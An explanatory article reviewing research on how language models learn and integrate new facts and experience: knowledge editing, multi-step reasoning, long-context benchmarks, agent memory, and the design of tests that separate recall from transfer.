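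After fine-tuning, the hidden state for the description at layer 24 was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38 percent of questions, up from 23 percent. So the model could answer "Latvia" when asked for the citizenship, but the part of the network that works out the language was often still using something closer to "Russia".

Patching the correct entity into the fine-tuned models raised their accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions from 21–28 percent to 35–55 percent. Patching in the old entity or an unrelated one gave an accuracy of at most 20 percent. This is good causal evidence that the second reasoning step still works if it gets a usable bridge entity.

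Shi's training method, LEGIBLE, tries to produce that bridge from the start. It adds two terms to the usual training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

L = L_text + w × (L_read + L_keep).

L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the words of the new fact, and w sets the weight of the added terms (3 in the main tests). The main addition is

L_read = ‖h(d) − e(o)‖² / ‖e(o)‖².

Here d is a description of the bridge, such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", and h(d) is its hidden state at the layer where the second step finishes using it. The target e(o) is the original model's hidden state for "Latvia" in the plain sentence, at the same layer. The loss is zero when h(d) and e(o) are identical. L_keep uses the same kind of distance to discourage changes to the hidden states for descriptions of other people's citizenship. The training data contains no two-step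 questions.

| Accuracy on two-step questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% | 61% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% | 38% |
| CaKE (adds practice questions) | 27% | 34% | 31% | 42% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% | 78% |

So the models used the new facts more successfully than the facts they already knew. The scoring was lenient, because it accepted the right answer anywhere in a short output and gave each model two attempts with different wording. Under a stricter rule, LEGIBLE still scored 45 to 53 percent, compared with 30 to 37 percent for the original models.

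The choice of target also matters. Shi changed only the target, training the description's hidden state towards the numbers that make the model output the word "Latvia". Accuracy was 22 to 23 percent, lower than with plain fine-tuning.

Dai and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis, but their remedy was less successful. Copying an entity's hidden state from one layer to another raised their models' accuracy on chained questions from 5–18 percent to 18–54 percent, though they chose the best layers after seeing the results. They then trained models to make a middle layer resemble a later one, which nearly doubled accuracy on these questions in two Qwen models. When Shi tried this training method on the 213 questions, accuracy was 11 to 25 percent, again below plain fine-tuning. Making layers resemble each other may not be enough if neither contains the bridge in the right form.

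LEGIBLE has the serious side effect of damaging a model's knowledge of related facts, although plain fine-tuning does more damage. After an edit to one person's citizenship, a model may give wrong answers about other people's citizenship. The three smaller models were tested on questions about the same relation that they had answered correctly before the edit. They still got only 46 to 66 percent right with LEGIBLE, and 26 to 42 percent with plain fine-tuning.

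The method also relies on the model having already learned about the bridge entity. It can teach that Lipnitskaya is Latvian because the model has a detailed representation of Latvia to use as a target, but there is no such target for the invented Hay. It did raise accuracy on half-invented facts like those used for Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, from 17 to 49 percent in Llama-3-8B and from 11 to 41 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. All the main tests required answers without written reasoning, and the largest model had 14 billion weights, so it is unclear how much of this applies to the much larger models that most people use.

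### Is reasoning practice the missing part?

Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) explain the gap differently in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*. They argue that updating a model's knowledge is fundamentally a reasoning problem, and that a model needs practice on tasks it can't complete without the new fact.

Their method first places each fact in a short background story. The model then writes its own practice questions, which combine the new fact with something it already knows. After learning that Robert Sterling runs McDonald's, for example, it might ask for the slogan of the company he leads. One copy of the model, the teacher, answers with the story in its prompt. Another copy, the student, usually has to answer without it and trains to match the teacher by minimising

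D_KL(p(r | c, q) ‖ p′(r | q)).

This measures how far the student's probabilities p′ for a response r differ from the teacher's probabilities p. Both are conditioned on the question q, and the teacher's are also conditioned on the story c. The student thus learns to do from its weights what the teacher can do with the story.

On a set of invented changes, Qwen3-32B recalled every new fact after ordinary fine-tuning but answered only 23.7 percent of the multi-step questions directly. The new method raised this to 89.0 percent. As a control, the researchers kept the teacher and student but used only practice questions that asked for the new fact itself, and accuracy was 36.0 percent. Most of the improvement in this experiment therefore came from the multi-step practice.

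Shi found much smaller benefits from practice. CaKE, which adds multi-step questions written by another language model, did about as well as plain fine-tuning on the 213 questions. Its gain on a wider test came entirely from questions whose answers had appeared in its training text. Shi also tried a version of Gao and colleagues' method, with about five practice questions per fact. It scored 34 to 38 percent, slightly above the 30 percent for plain fine-tuning.

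These results don't refute Gao and colleagues, who used models with 32 and 70 billion weights, trained them on many facts at once, and tested them on questions involving up to four new facts. Rewording the test questions also made little difference to the models' scores, so the models had not merely learned the wording of the practice questions. But a reworded question can still have an answer that came up in practice. The two explanations may be compatible, if enough of the right practice also gives the bridge a usable form. Measuring the hidden states of Gao and colleagues' models would help show whether it does.

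### Rote learning as a starting point

Memorisation can still be a good basis for later learning, as Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) show in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*. They first trained models on pairs of invented names, such as Gene Finley and Cody Ross, with a meaningless symbol between them. They then trained the models on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?". The models came to treat the symbol as meaning "mother", and they could answer the same question about pairs they had only memorised.

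Very little of this second kind of training was needed. After Qwen2.5-1.5B had memorised 100 facts about authors, training it on one of them with one question wording was enough for it to answer about 75 percent of questions in new wordings. More rote repetition also helped. With 50 facts in the second stage, accuracy on new wordings was 35 percent if the model had first gone through the memorised pairs 3 times, and 98 percent if it had done so 20 times.

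However, a familiar fact in a new wording is still close to a review question. The benefits for reasoning were smaller:

| Question type | Without this training | With it | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 0% | 26% | 100% |
| Two-step | 14% | 36% | 95% |

The second stage included reversals of some of the other facts, so the models had already seen how to answer reversed questions. The two-step result is also less regular than it looks in the table. Accuracy was 14 percent after 5, 10 or 15 rounds of memorising the first set of facts, and rose only with 20 rounds.

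Dai and colleagues offer a reason why repetition only sometimes helps. As they continued training, facts gradually became usable in more layers, sometimes enough for the model to start answering chained questions. But once a model can recall a fact perfectly, the training loss is close to zero and the weights hardly change, so for some facts this spread stopped before the model could answer such questions.

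### What written reasoning changes

Most of the low scores above come from models that had to answer immediately. When Balesni and colleagues let their models reason in writing first, a model could write that Russ is married to Hay, and that Hay was born in Showing. The bridge was then a word in the context, and the second step could start from it just as it had in training. In effect, one integration question had become two review questions. All four models did well this way, including on the 243 trios for which they had never seen a combined question. (It is less clear how writing would help with a reversed fact, which has no intermediate step to write down.)

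The models in that experiment had also trained on examples of such written answers. Dai and colleagues only asked three Qwen2.5 models to think step by step. Accuracy rose from 8–12 percent to 13–39 percent on chained questions, but fell from 77–80 percent to 24–40 percent on questions about what two things had in common.

Written reasoning can also lead a model to reject a new fact. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on practice questions with only the final answers, then asked it to reason in writing. When the new facts were realistic changes, such as a new chief executive, written reasoning raised accuracy on questions that required several of them from 71.9 percent with direct answers to 99.0 percent. When the changes were implausible, it lowered accuracy from 89.0 to 43.6 percent. In one case, the model had learned that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj. It recalled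 this at first, then called it fictional and reverted to what it had learned before the change.

Training on the teacher's written reasoning as well as its answers raised accuracy on the implausible changes to 83.0 percent. But the marriage was fictional, so doubt was a reasonable response. Tests that use invented changes to well-known facts may therefore underestimate how well training on written reasoning would work for genuine updates.

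## Does learning from recent material carry over to new tasks?

Putting new facts in the prompt removed most of the failures of fine-tuned models, but each question in those experiments needed only a few short facts. People often ask for more than this. They give a model a long manual and ask for a finished piece of work, let an agent keep notes on past tasks, or train a model on solved examples, hoping it will do better next time. To test this, researchers use held-out tasks, which they exclude from everything the model practised or trained on.

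### A whole rulebook in the prompt

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created CL-bench to test whether models can learn from long source material and use what they learn. Experts prepared 500 sets of material and 1,899 tasks, spending about 20 hours on each set and its tasks. A set might contain the laws and court cases of a fictional country, the manual for a new product, or the data from an experiment. The experts invented the material, altered something real, or chose sources so recent or obscure that models were unlikely to know them. The average input is 10,400 tokens and the longest is 65,000.

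Ten models, all using extended reasoning, solved an average of 17.2 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.1 did best, with 23.7 percent. In a separate check, a model given the tasks without the material solved less than 1 percent, so prior knowledge is rarely enough to solve them.

Models did worst, solving 11.8 percent of tasks on average, when they had to discover a pattern in data or reason about a simulated environment rather than apply a rule stated in the material. The type of task mattered even within one subject. All ten models solved more than 29 percent of the tasks on legal regulations, which mostly involve finding the right provision and applying it. They did much worse on legal advice, which requires judgement about a complicated case. Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 percentage points lower on legal advice than on regulations.

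Dou and colleagues sorted the failed answers by type of error. They labeled an answer "ignored" if the model overlooked something in the context, and "misused" if it applied something incorrectly. An answer could get both labels. Of GPT-5.1's failures, 55.3 percent ignored context and 61.5 percent misused it. The share that ignored context tended to be lower for higher-scoring models, but the share that misused it was between 60 and 66 percent for all ten models. Stronger models may still be better at applying what they read, because these are shares of each model's failures, and a stronger model's failures come from a harder set of tasks.

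In one task, the model is given a programming manual for delivery drones. The user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods in gusting wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks using a command that isn't in the manual. Gemini 3 Pro checked the command against the manual and correctly refused to use it. But it failed to build a working plan from the same manual, because its alternative left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and never filled in the drone's number or the destination.

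More reasoning helped only a little. GPT-5.1 solved 21.2 percent of tasks at low reasoning effort and 23.7 percent at high effort. With GPT-5.2, extra effort made almost no difference on several types of task and lowered the score on others.

### How much of the low score comes from strict marking?

CL-bench marks each answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria, 16.6 on average, and counts a task as solved only if the answer meets all of them. If a model meets each criterion with probability p, and the criteria are independent, its chance of solving a task with n criteria is pⁿ. For a model that gets nine requirements out of ten right, that gives

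0.9^16.6 ≈ 0.17,

which happens to match the ten models' average. A score of 17 percent is therefore compatible with answers that are mostly correct. The same rule affects the check without the source material, since a model could know a good part of an answer and still fail.

However, the criteria are not really independent, and the models did not reach 90 percent. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that GPT-5.1 at medium effort met 76.0 percent of the criteria and solved 22.6 percent of the tasks. If the criteria were independent, meeting 76 percent would solve only about 1 percent of tasks of average length. The model must have met every criterion in some tasks and missed many in others, although variation in the number of criteria per task also contributes to the gap. Strict marking makes the scores look worse, but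 the model still missed about a quarter of the individual criteria.

GPT-5.1 failed 281 tasks, about 15 percent of the total, by a single criterion. In three quarters of these, it missed a local rule about how to respond, not a fact. For example, the material might require a log to include the exact label "Sequence_Gap_Warning" whenever an event number is missing. A model that reports the missing number without that label has found the fact but still fails. Zhong and colleagues could infer only 23.3 percent of such rules from the user's question, but traced 95.5 percent to the task or its source material.

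The researchers then had models list the local rules, draft an answer, check it against the list and correct it. This raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.6 to 28.1 percent, Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1 to 22.3, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 14.1 to 19.4. Lists of rules from other tasks lowered the score below its starting point, and a general critique that used the same amount of computing did not help. None of twelve existing methods for searching the material or checking answers raised the score by more than one point.

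The lists covered 94.4 percent of the criteria about local rules, so the model could usually find these rules when told to look for them. It still failed more than 70 percent of the tasks even when given the list, so finding a rule seems to be a separate problem from reliably following it alongside a dozen others.

The highest score in either study, 28.1 percent, came from a 2025 model, and newer models may do much better. CL-bench also has no review questions about the same material, so when a model fails a task on the fictional country's laws, we can't tell whether it could have stated the relevant law. The benchmark therefore shows that using new material is hard for models, but not how often they can recall material they can't use.

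### Agents that repair old failures

In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn from their own mistakes. For each of ten models, they picked tasks that the model had failed three times in a row. The agent started with an empty memory, attempted these tasks one after another, and wrote lessons from each new failure. It did not see scores or correct answers, and the software skipped any tasks it solved. The researchers then retested the agent on the failed tasks, and separately tested it on held-out tasks with its memory frozen.

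They used ReasoningBank and two other systems: SkillOpt, which edits a document of instructions, and Evo-Harness, which combines general advice with procedures for particular kinds of task. The tasks covered simulated housework, customer service, web browsing and online shopping. Agents recovered some of the tasks they had failed, but their results on held-out tasks mostly stayed flat or got worse:

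| Model and system | Held-out tasks | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, ReasoningBank | Reddit-style forum | 25.9 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, ReasoningBank | Reddit-style forum | 55.6 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReasoningBank | Shop administration | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | Online shopping | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| GLM-5.1, SkillOpt | Online shopping | 27.4 | 27.7 |
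| Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | Online shopping | 21.6 | 32.2 |

The last row is an exception, and a few other SkillOpt agents also improved at shopping. Some of the losses are smaller than they look, because the forum had only 27 held-out tasks and the drop from 55.6 to 48.1 is a difference of two tasks. But the overall pattern held across the systems and environments, even when three of the models had 800 housework tasks to learn from.

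The evidence of repair also needs some caution, because an agent may solve a task on a later attempt by luck. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of retrying alone in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*. On 87 command-line tasks, their agent solved 28 with one attempt and 51 with up to four attempts, with no change to its memory. When the software rewrote the memory after each failure, the total rose only to 53. Zhao and colleagues chose tasks that models had failed repeatedly, which leaves less room for luck, but their main recovery figures do not subtract the effect of retrying.

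Many of the stored lessons were wrong. In one housework task, an agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on a shelf, left it there to look for the lamp, and ran out of steps. The agent then recorded its search as a success and stored the advice to always finish one type of container before trying another. Reviewers looked for four kinds of error, including crediting a harmful step and blaming the wrong cause. Each kind appeared in about 20 to 53 percent of the memory updates they inspected, depending on the model, system and task.

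Bad lessons explain only part of the problem. With only the lessons that people had verified as correct, agents recovered somewhat more of their failed tasks in all five combinations tested, but in four of the five they scored no better on held-out tasks than with an empty memory. The lessons were true but tied to the particular steps and conditions of the original task.

With Qwen3.5-27B, memories of successful attempts produced larger gains on held-out tasks than memories of failures. Showing the agent its official results after each failure, or letting it go back and investigate, helped less. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a success shows how several actions fit together into a complete procedure, while a failure shows only that something went wrong. That is plausible, but the successes and failures also came from different tasks. The model had already solved the first group in all three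 attempts and had never solved the second. A fairer test would compare successes and failures on the same tasks.

### A memory that helped on 86 unseen tasks

Yu and colleagues also had an agent learn from failures, and it did improve on new tasks. The agent handled requests from simulated shop customers, such as returns and exchanges, by changing a database. The researchers divided 114 tasks into 16 for writing the agent's memory, 12 for screening changes to it, and 86 held out for testing. A separate AI agent read detailed records of the customer-service agent's failures on the first 16 tasks and edited the memory over several rounds. The customer-service agent's own model, Doubao-2.0-Pro, stayed the same.

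| Memory | Success on the 86 held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| Empty | 54.1% |
| Run A, rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 63.1%, 66.0%, 66.0% |
| Run B, rounds 1, 2 and 4 | 64.5%, 64.8%, 57.8% |
| Run C, round 1, round 2 and final | 64.5%, 71.5%, 63.4% |

Eight of the nine memories raised success by 9.0 to 17.4 points over an empty memory. The ninth, from round 4 of run B, had a fault that kept the software from ever using it on the held-out tasks, so it serves as an accidental control. When the researchers tested the same empty memory twice, the scores were identical, but the 95 percent interval for the difference ran from about −7 to +7 points. The gains over an empty memory are therefore convincing, but most of the differences between the memories are too small to be. The 17.4-point gain is also the best of nine results, and run C lost about half of it by the end.

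The original agent's most common problem was failing to make required changes to the database. Across the tasks that required a change, it ended 42 percent of conversations without making one. In one case, a customer asked to return two skateboards and a smart watch and to exchange an e-reader. The agent confirmed the requests and said it would take care of them, but it never updated the database.

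With the new memory, the software kept a list of unfinished requests and crossed one off only when the database returned a receipt. When the agent drafted a change, the software held it back, showed the agent the relevant written advice, and let the agent redraft it. The share of conversations that ended without any change fell to 16 percent.

Most of the improvement came from the list. In a test on all 114 tasks, the list alone raised success by 23.9 points, the written advice alone by 2.0 (which could easily be chance), and both together by 25.4. When the same advice stayed in the prompt throughout and the agent had to decide when to apply it, success was 65.6 percent, compared with 83.6 percent when the software showed each piece at the right moment. Running the software with an empty memory made no measurable difference on four other models, so the improvement came from what the memory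 had added.

The benefit was fairly narrow. On airline tasks, where the agent already succeeded 73 to 81 percent of the time, new memories made no measurable difference to its success on held-out tasks. When the researchers gave the shop memory to those four other models, GPT-OSS-20B gained 10.2 points over the empty memory, and the other three gained between 0 and 2. The memory also raised Claude Opus 5's score from 72.4 to 87.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 58.3 to 76.1, but those scores cover all 114 tasks, including the 28 that the researchers had used to write and screen the memory.

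This memory carried over while those of Zhao and colleagues mostly didn't, probably because so many of the shop failures had the same cause. A rule against forgetting a promised change is as useful for an e-reader as for a skateboard, and the software applied it whenever a request was still open. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the model that failed a task also had to diagnose the failure, which may have made such a rule harder to find. Knowing which attempts had failed may also have helped, but Zhao and colleagues got only small gains from revealing results. Screening is an unlikely explanation too, because Yu and colleagues got similar gains in a run that ignored the screening on the 12 separate tasks. Nobody has yet tested these differences one at a time.

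### What kind of experience carries over?

Experience can help even when the new tasks are of a different type. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent on six benchmarks, ranging from short programming puzzles to machine learning research. On each benchmark, the agent could retrieve memories only from the other five. With GPT-5-mini, the share of tasks it solved within three attempts rose from 52.3 to 56.0 percent. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 2.6 points and Qwen3-Coder gained 1.8.

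Memories stored as short, general insights produced the full gain, while complete logs of earlier commands raised GPT-5-mini's average to only 53.4 percent. One agent with a log copied a command from an old housing-price task, including an option that its version of the software did not accept, and the program crashed. Another agent used an insight from a programming puzzle, to write a quick test for every small fix, and repaired a bug in Django, a large web framework, that it had failed to fix without memory. Kim and colleagues classified how memories had turned failures into successes. Most of the gains came from working habits, such as inspecting files first and checking the result, and only 5.5 percent came from knowledge of particular algorithms.

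General advice can also be wrong for a new task. In *RecurSciBench*, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026) let four agent systems learn from six collections of scientific tasks, then tested each of the 24 resulting agents on the same 20 new tasks. Average scores changed by between −3.3 and +2.6 percent, and half the changes were negative. Every agent did worse than before on at least eight tasks. With so few tasks and such small changes, many of the differences in average score may be noise, but the individual cases are informative.

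One agent learned from chemistry tasks to test its models under the same conditions as the final evaluation. In a later physics task, it had to predict how a material would respond at times later than those in the data. It also predicted forward in time in its practice tests, and all three of its attempts beat all three attempts made before it learned this. Another agent learned to choose the simplest of several models with nearly equal scores, which is a sensible precaution against overfitting. On a task about carbon dioxide flows, it had only three years of data, so its scores were too imprecise to show which model was best. In two of its three attempts, it submitted a plain historical average, which ignored the weather data supplied for the prediction.

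Both rules are general, so generality is evidently not enough for a rule to carry over to a new task. The first rule worked because the new task had the same structure as the tasks the rule came from. The second needed a condition that the agent had not stored with it, roughly "when the candidates can be told apart using the validation data". The shop memory fits this explanation because its main rule had a clear condition (an unfinished request) that the software could check.

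### Training on practice that a program can check

Training can also store experience in a model's weights. *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (Schröder, 2026) describes a system that generates practice tasks, runs a model's attempts to see which work, and trains a small add-on to the model with the verified results. The system repeats this cycle, and each repetition is called a generation.

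Schröder measures two kinds of improvement:

- **Acquisition** is the gain in pass rate on held-out tasks from the generator that also produced the practice tasks.
- **Transfer** is the gain on an independent examination that plays no part in generating tasks, training or choosing models.

Acquisition is more demanding than a review question because its tasks are new. But those tasks still follow the generator's patterns, just as the new pictures of stars and moons shared the layout of the training pictures. Only the examination tests whether the model learned something that works on tasks from outside that generator.

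In one experiment, a model with 4 billion weights learned to predict the output of short programs in the language Lua. It wrote its own practice programs, and the correct answers came from running them. Over four generations, its examination accuracy rose from 5.05 to 13.24 percent. Most of that gain came in the first generation (5.07 points) and the second (1.59 points), and the later gains were too small to distinguish from chance. On types of program that no earlier examination had used, accuracy rose by 3.25 points from 1.38 percent.

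The other experiment involved editing files with Vim, a text editor that users control by typing commands. A larger model wrote practice tasks from the manual and supplied most of the verified solutions, so the models in training learned mainly from the larger model's successes. The test had 100 tasks written by people, and the untrained models failed every valid attempt.

| First generation | Pass rate on new generated tasks | Pass rate on the examination | Examination gain ÷ generated-task gain |
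|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, larger editing jobs | 2.7% → 28.6% | 0% → 2.75% | 0.11 |
| 8B model, larger editing jobs | 4.0% → 37.9% | 0% → 6.25% | 0.18 |
| 4B model, small tasks from each section of the manual | 11.2% → 62.5% | 0% → 1.8% | 0.04 |

A separate experiment with the 4B model and larger editing jobs gave a ratio of 0.20. With this kind of practice, the examination gain was a tenth to a fifth of the gain on generated tasks. Schröder excludes the 8B examination result from the formal conclusions because too many of the untrained model's attempts failed for technical reasons. The small tasks produced by far the largest gain on generated tasks and the smallest on the examination, so high scores on generated tasks predicted transfer poorly.

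Some learning still carried over to new tasks. The 4B model trained on larger jobs in the separate experiment passed 42 of 1,200 examination attempts and solved 25 of the 100 tasks at least once. As a control, Schröder trained the model on solutions to the small tasks but paired each solution with another task's request. That model passed none of its 1,200 attempts. It also did worse than the untrained model on generated tasks, apparently because it had learned to ignore the request. The teacher passed 62.25 percent of its examination attempts, compared with 3.5 percent for the model trained on larger jobs.

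The gains were much larger on 228 easier exercises, also written by hand. One trained 4B model passed 41 percent of its attempts, compared with 15 percent for the untrained model. Almost all of this improvement came from the 168 exercises that tested a single idea. On the 60 that combined several ideas, every model's pass rate stayed close to zero. This looks like the difference between transfer and integration questions, although the combined exercises may have been too hard for models of this size.

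Schröder continued the Vim experiment for two more generations but could not tell whether transfer continued at the earlier rate or stopped altogether. The later models scored 1.2 to 6.1 points higher than their predecessors on generated tasks, averaged over repeated training runs. If a tenth to a fifth of that carried over, they would gain 0.1 to 1.3 points on the examination. But with 100 tasks and four attempts at each, the examination could reliably detect only gains of 2.8 points or more. The same model, tested twice with no training in between, passed 25 of 400 attempts the first time and 30 the second, a difference of 1.25 points.

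Even the later gains on generated tasks were uncertain, because the software had saved how many attempts passed but not which tasks they belonged to. Eleven passes might mean eleven tasks solved once each, or three tasks solved several times, and the first would be much better evidence of a general improvement. Schröder had not kept the trained add-ons from these runs either, so nobody could test the same models again.

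## How can a test expose the gap?

LearnerAgent's exams could not show whether models missed its trap questions because they reused answers or because those questions were harder than the rest. A better test needs to give the same model matched questions under several conditions.

### A family of questions for one rule

The permit lesson (40 marks, half price for residents under 20) includes Ben's practice item, and an earlier lesson sets the rate of 3 crowns to the mark. Suppose a third lesson adds that a town map costs 7 crowns. One family of questions could then look like this:

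| Type | Question | Answer | Informative wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ben, a resident aged 30, applies for a permit. How much does he pay? | 40 marks | 20: discount applied to everyone |
| Rewording | What does the office charge Ben, who is 30 and lives in the town, for a permit? | 40 marks | 20: as above |
| Trap | Ana, a resident aged 19, applies for a permit. How much does she pay? | 20 marks | 40: Ben's answer, or discount overlooked |
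| Transfer, fresh wording | A family living in the town wants a permit for its 19-year-old daughter. What will the office charge? | 20 marks | 40: discount overlooked |
| Integration, two lessons | What does a permit cost in crowns for a resident aged 19? | 60 crowns | 120: no discount; 20: no conversion |
| Integration, three lessons | A resident aged 19 buys a permit and a town map. What is the total in crowns? | 67 crowns | 127: no discount; 27: no conversion |

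The last four questions all use the same age, so the main difference between the trap and the fresh question is that one sounds like Ben's. If the trap were about a 19-year-old and the fresh question about a 12-year-old, the trap might be harder only because 19 is close to the limit.

Each question must also be answerable on its own. "How many crowns does Ana pay?" is not, because Ana's age appears only in the trap question. A model that had just answered that she pays 40 marks might also use that wrong amount in the conversion, so the tester should ask each question in a separate conversation.

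An answer of 40 to the trap is still ambiguous, because the model may have reused the practice answer or overlooked the discount. One solution is to write a second family that reverses the two cases, with a practice item about a 12-year-old who pays 20 marks and a trap about a 30-year-old. A model that overlooks the discount will get this trap right, so an answer of 20 is better evidence of reuse.

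The test also needs some near-copies of the practice item with unchanged answers, such as one about Carl, a resident aged 45. Otherwise a model could do well by assuming that any question resembling Ben's has a different answer. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem in an early version of its multi-step deduction task, where every false statement mentioned a category that was absent from the premises. A rule that answered "true" whenever the category appeared in the premises got all 800 items right without any deduction. Testers can look for such patterns by trying a few crude rules on the questions before they test a model.

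### Does rewording change only the words?

A model that has learned the price should do about as well on the reworded question as on the original. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested this on 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each question and an "indirect-reference" version, which described a key person or thing instead of naming it. Six models averaged 61.5 percent on the originals, 56.4 percent on the paraphrases and 54.5 percent on the indirect versions.

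The averages combine very different results. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each lost about 14 points on both new versions, while GPT-4o gained 9 points on the paraphrases, which it had written. DeepSeek-R1 also gained, but it scored only 29 percent on the originals, barely better than guessing among four options. The paper attributes this to an unusual form of memorisation, though a fault in how the software read the model's answers seems at least as likely. The largest drops, of about 20 points in law and ethics, are based on about 17 questions per subject.

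An indirect reference also adds a step, because the model must work out what the description refers to before answering. A question with an indirect reference is therefore more like the two-step questions that fine-tuned models failed than like a pure rewording. A reworded permit question should therefore state Ben's age and residence as plainly as the original does.

Even a fair rewording can be hard for a model that learned the material through fine-tuning. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) trained models on new facts about capitals, written as plain statements, and then asked for them in several forms. The models retrieved the facts much better if earlier training had included those forms of request, even when the earlier examples were about currencies or gave wrong capitals. So a fine-tuned model that misses a reworded question may have stored the fact but lack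 practice with that kind of request. A tester can check this by asking for well-known facts in the same form.

Who writes the questions also matters. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on questions about scientific papers from before and after each model's training cutoff. Better scores on the older papers would suggest that the model had memorised some of them. On fill-in-the-blank questions taken from abstracts, three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points lower on the newer papers. But when o4-mini wrote multi-step questions from the same collection of papers, eight models scored on average 2.2 points higher on the newer ones.

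Those two sets of questions also test different skills, so the comparison is slightly imprecise. In a better-controlled second experiment, the researchers had o4-mini rewrite programming problems while keeping their solutions the same. The rewritten problems no longer showed a clear drop in performance after the cutoff.

If people write the original questions and a language model writes the traps, as in LearnerAgent, some of the difference in scores may come from the change of writer. It is safer for the same writer to produce the whole family of questions, including the original.

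### Conditions to compare

The tester can then give the same questions to separate copies of one model, each prepared differently:

| Condition | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| No study | What the model already knows or can guess |
| Study, with Ben's item replaced by a neutral one | What the lesson teaches without a misleading example |
| Full study | The combined effect of the lesson and the example |
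| Full study, with the lesson's text in the context at the test | Whether the model can use the lesson when it does not have to recall it |
| Full study, followed by many other lessons | Whether the learning lasts |

The no-study condition is necessary because an untaught model can score above chance. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions on which guessing would give 20 percent. A model that had trained on English and no Persian still scored 26.0 percent in Persian when the wrong options were hard to rule out, and 31.4 percent when they were random.

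The replacement for Ben's item should be something of similar length and format, such as a worked example about library fines. Pairing Ben's question with a wrong price would be a poor control, because it could train the model not to rely on the lesson. For a similar reason, Schröder called the control with mismatched requests and solutions "destructive, not neutral".

Questions on an unrelated subject are a useful extra check, since the permit lesson should not improve the answers. *Unsatz* (2026) uses this design with agents that investigate simulated worlds and write a program to describe each one. After the first world, an agent tries a related world with the same mechanism and a control world with a different one, each with and without the program from the first world. Across 35 such studies with nine models, agents solved six related worlds with the program and four without it, and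 no control worlds with the program and one without it. This is the right comparison, but the differences are far too small to support any conclusion.

Giving a model the text during the test is most useful when the material is stored in an agent's memory or the model's weights. If a fine-tuned model charges Ana 40 marks from memory but 20 with the lesson in its prompt, it has trouble recalling the rule or connecting it to the question. If the lesson was already in the prompt, this condition is the same as full study.

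To separate recency from retention, the tester asks the same review question immediately after the lesson and again after perhaps fifty other lessons. The first test could serve as practice for the second, so the tester can save the model's state after the lesson and use a separate copy for each test. The later lessons must not change the facts being tested, such as the price of a permit, or the delayed test will also measure whether the model relies on outdated information.

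Asking the trap question at both times is also useful. If review accuracy stays the same but the model gives Ben's answer less often after the delay, the trap probably worked partly because Ben's item was so recent.

### Removing information that the answer needs

Another way to check whether a model relies on the lesson is to remove part of it. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, did this with 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new sentences. For each example j, the researchers calculated a Question Damage Score:

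D_Q(j) = the number of questions that need a word found only in example j.

In a puzzle about Pali, for instance, only one example contained the word *hoti* ("is"), and two questions needed it. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example was essential in this way. The researchers deleted the example whose removal would do the most damage from each puzzle, and a random example in a separate version. They told the models to answer "N/A" when they lacked the information to solve a question.

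The models rarely abstained because of a deletion. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash almost never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 21 modified puzzles that it had attempted in their original form, but 10 of these had random deletions and 11 had targeted ones, so it was not responding to whether the missing example was essential. Scores changed little after the targeted deletions. Gemini's fell from 73.0 to 66.2 percent, and the other two fell by about 2 points.

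Small drops in score are expected because most questions in a damaged puzzle are still solvable. Majmudar and Filatova find it more striking that on 21 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well without an example it had judged necessary. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 70 to 90 percent. Gemini may have remembered published solutions or inferred the missing words from similar ones. But the models attempted each version only once and the scores cover whole puzzles, so some of these results may be ordinary variation on the undamaged questions. Scoring only the damaged questions would be more informative.

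In the permit family, deleting the sentence about the full price doesn't affect the questions, because Ben's item still includes that price. Deleting the exchange rate makes both integration questions unanswerable. Deleting the discount changes the right answer to Ana's question to 40, based on the remaining text. A model that still answers 20 must be getting the discount from somewhere else.

### Has the model already practised the test?

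Invented prices prevent a model from memorizing the answers in advance, but it could still have learned the method from the many word problems about discounts and currencies in its training data. Some of those problems may be the same question with different names.

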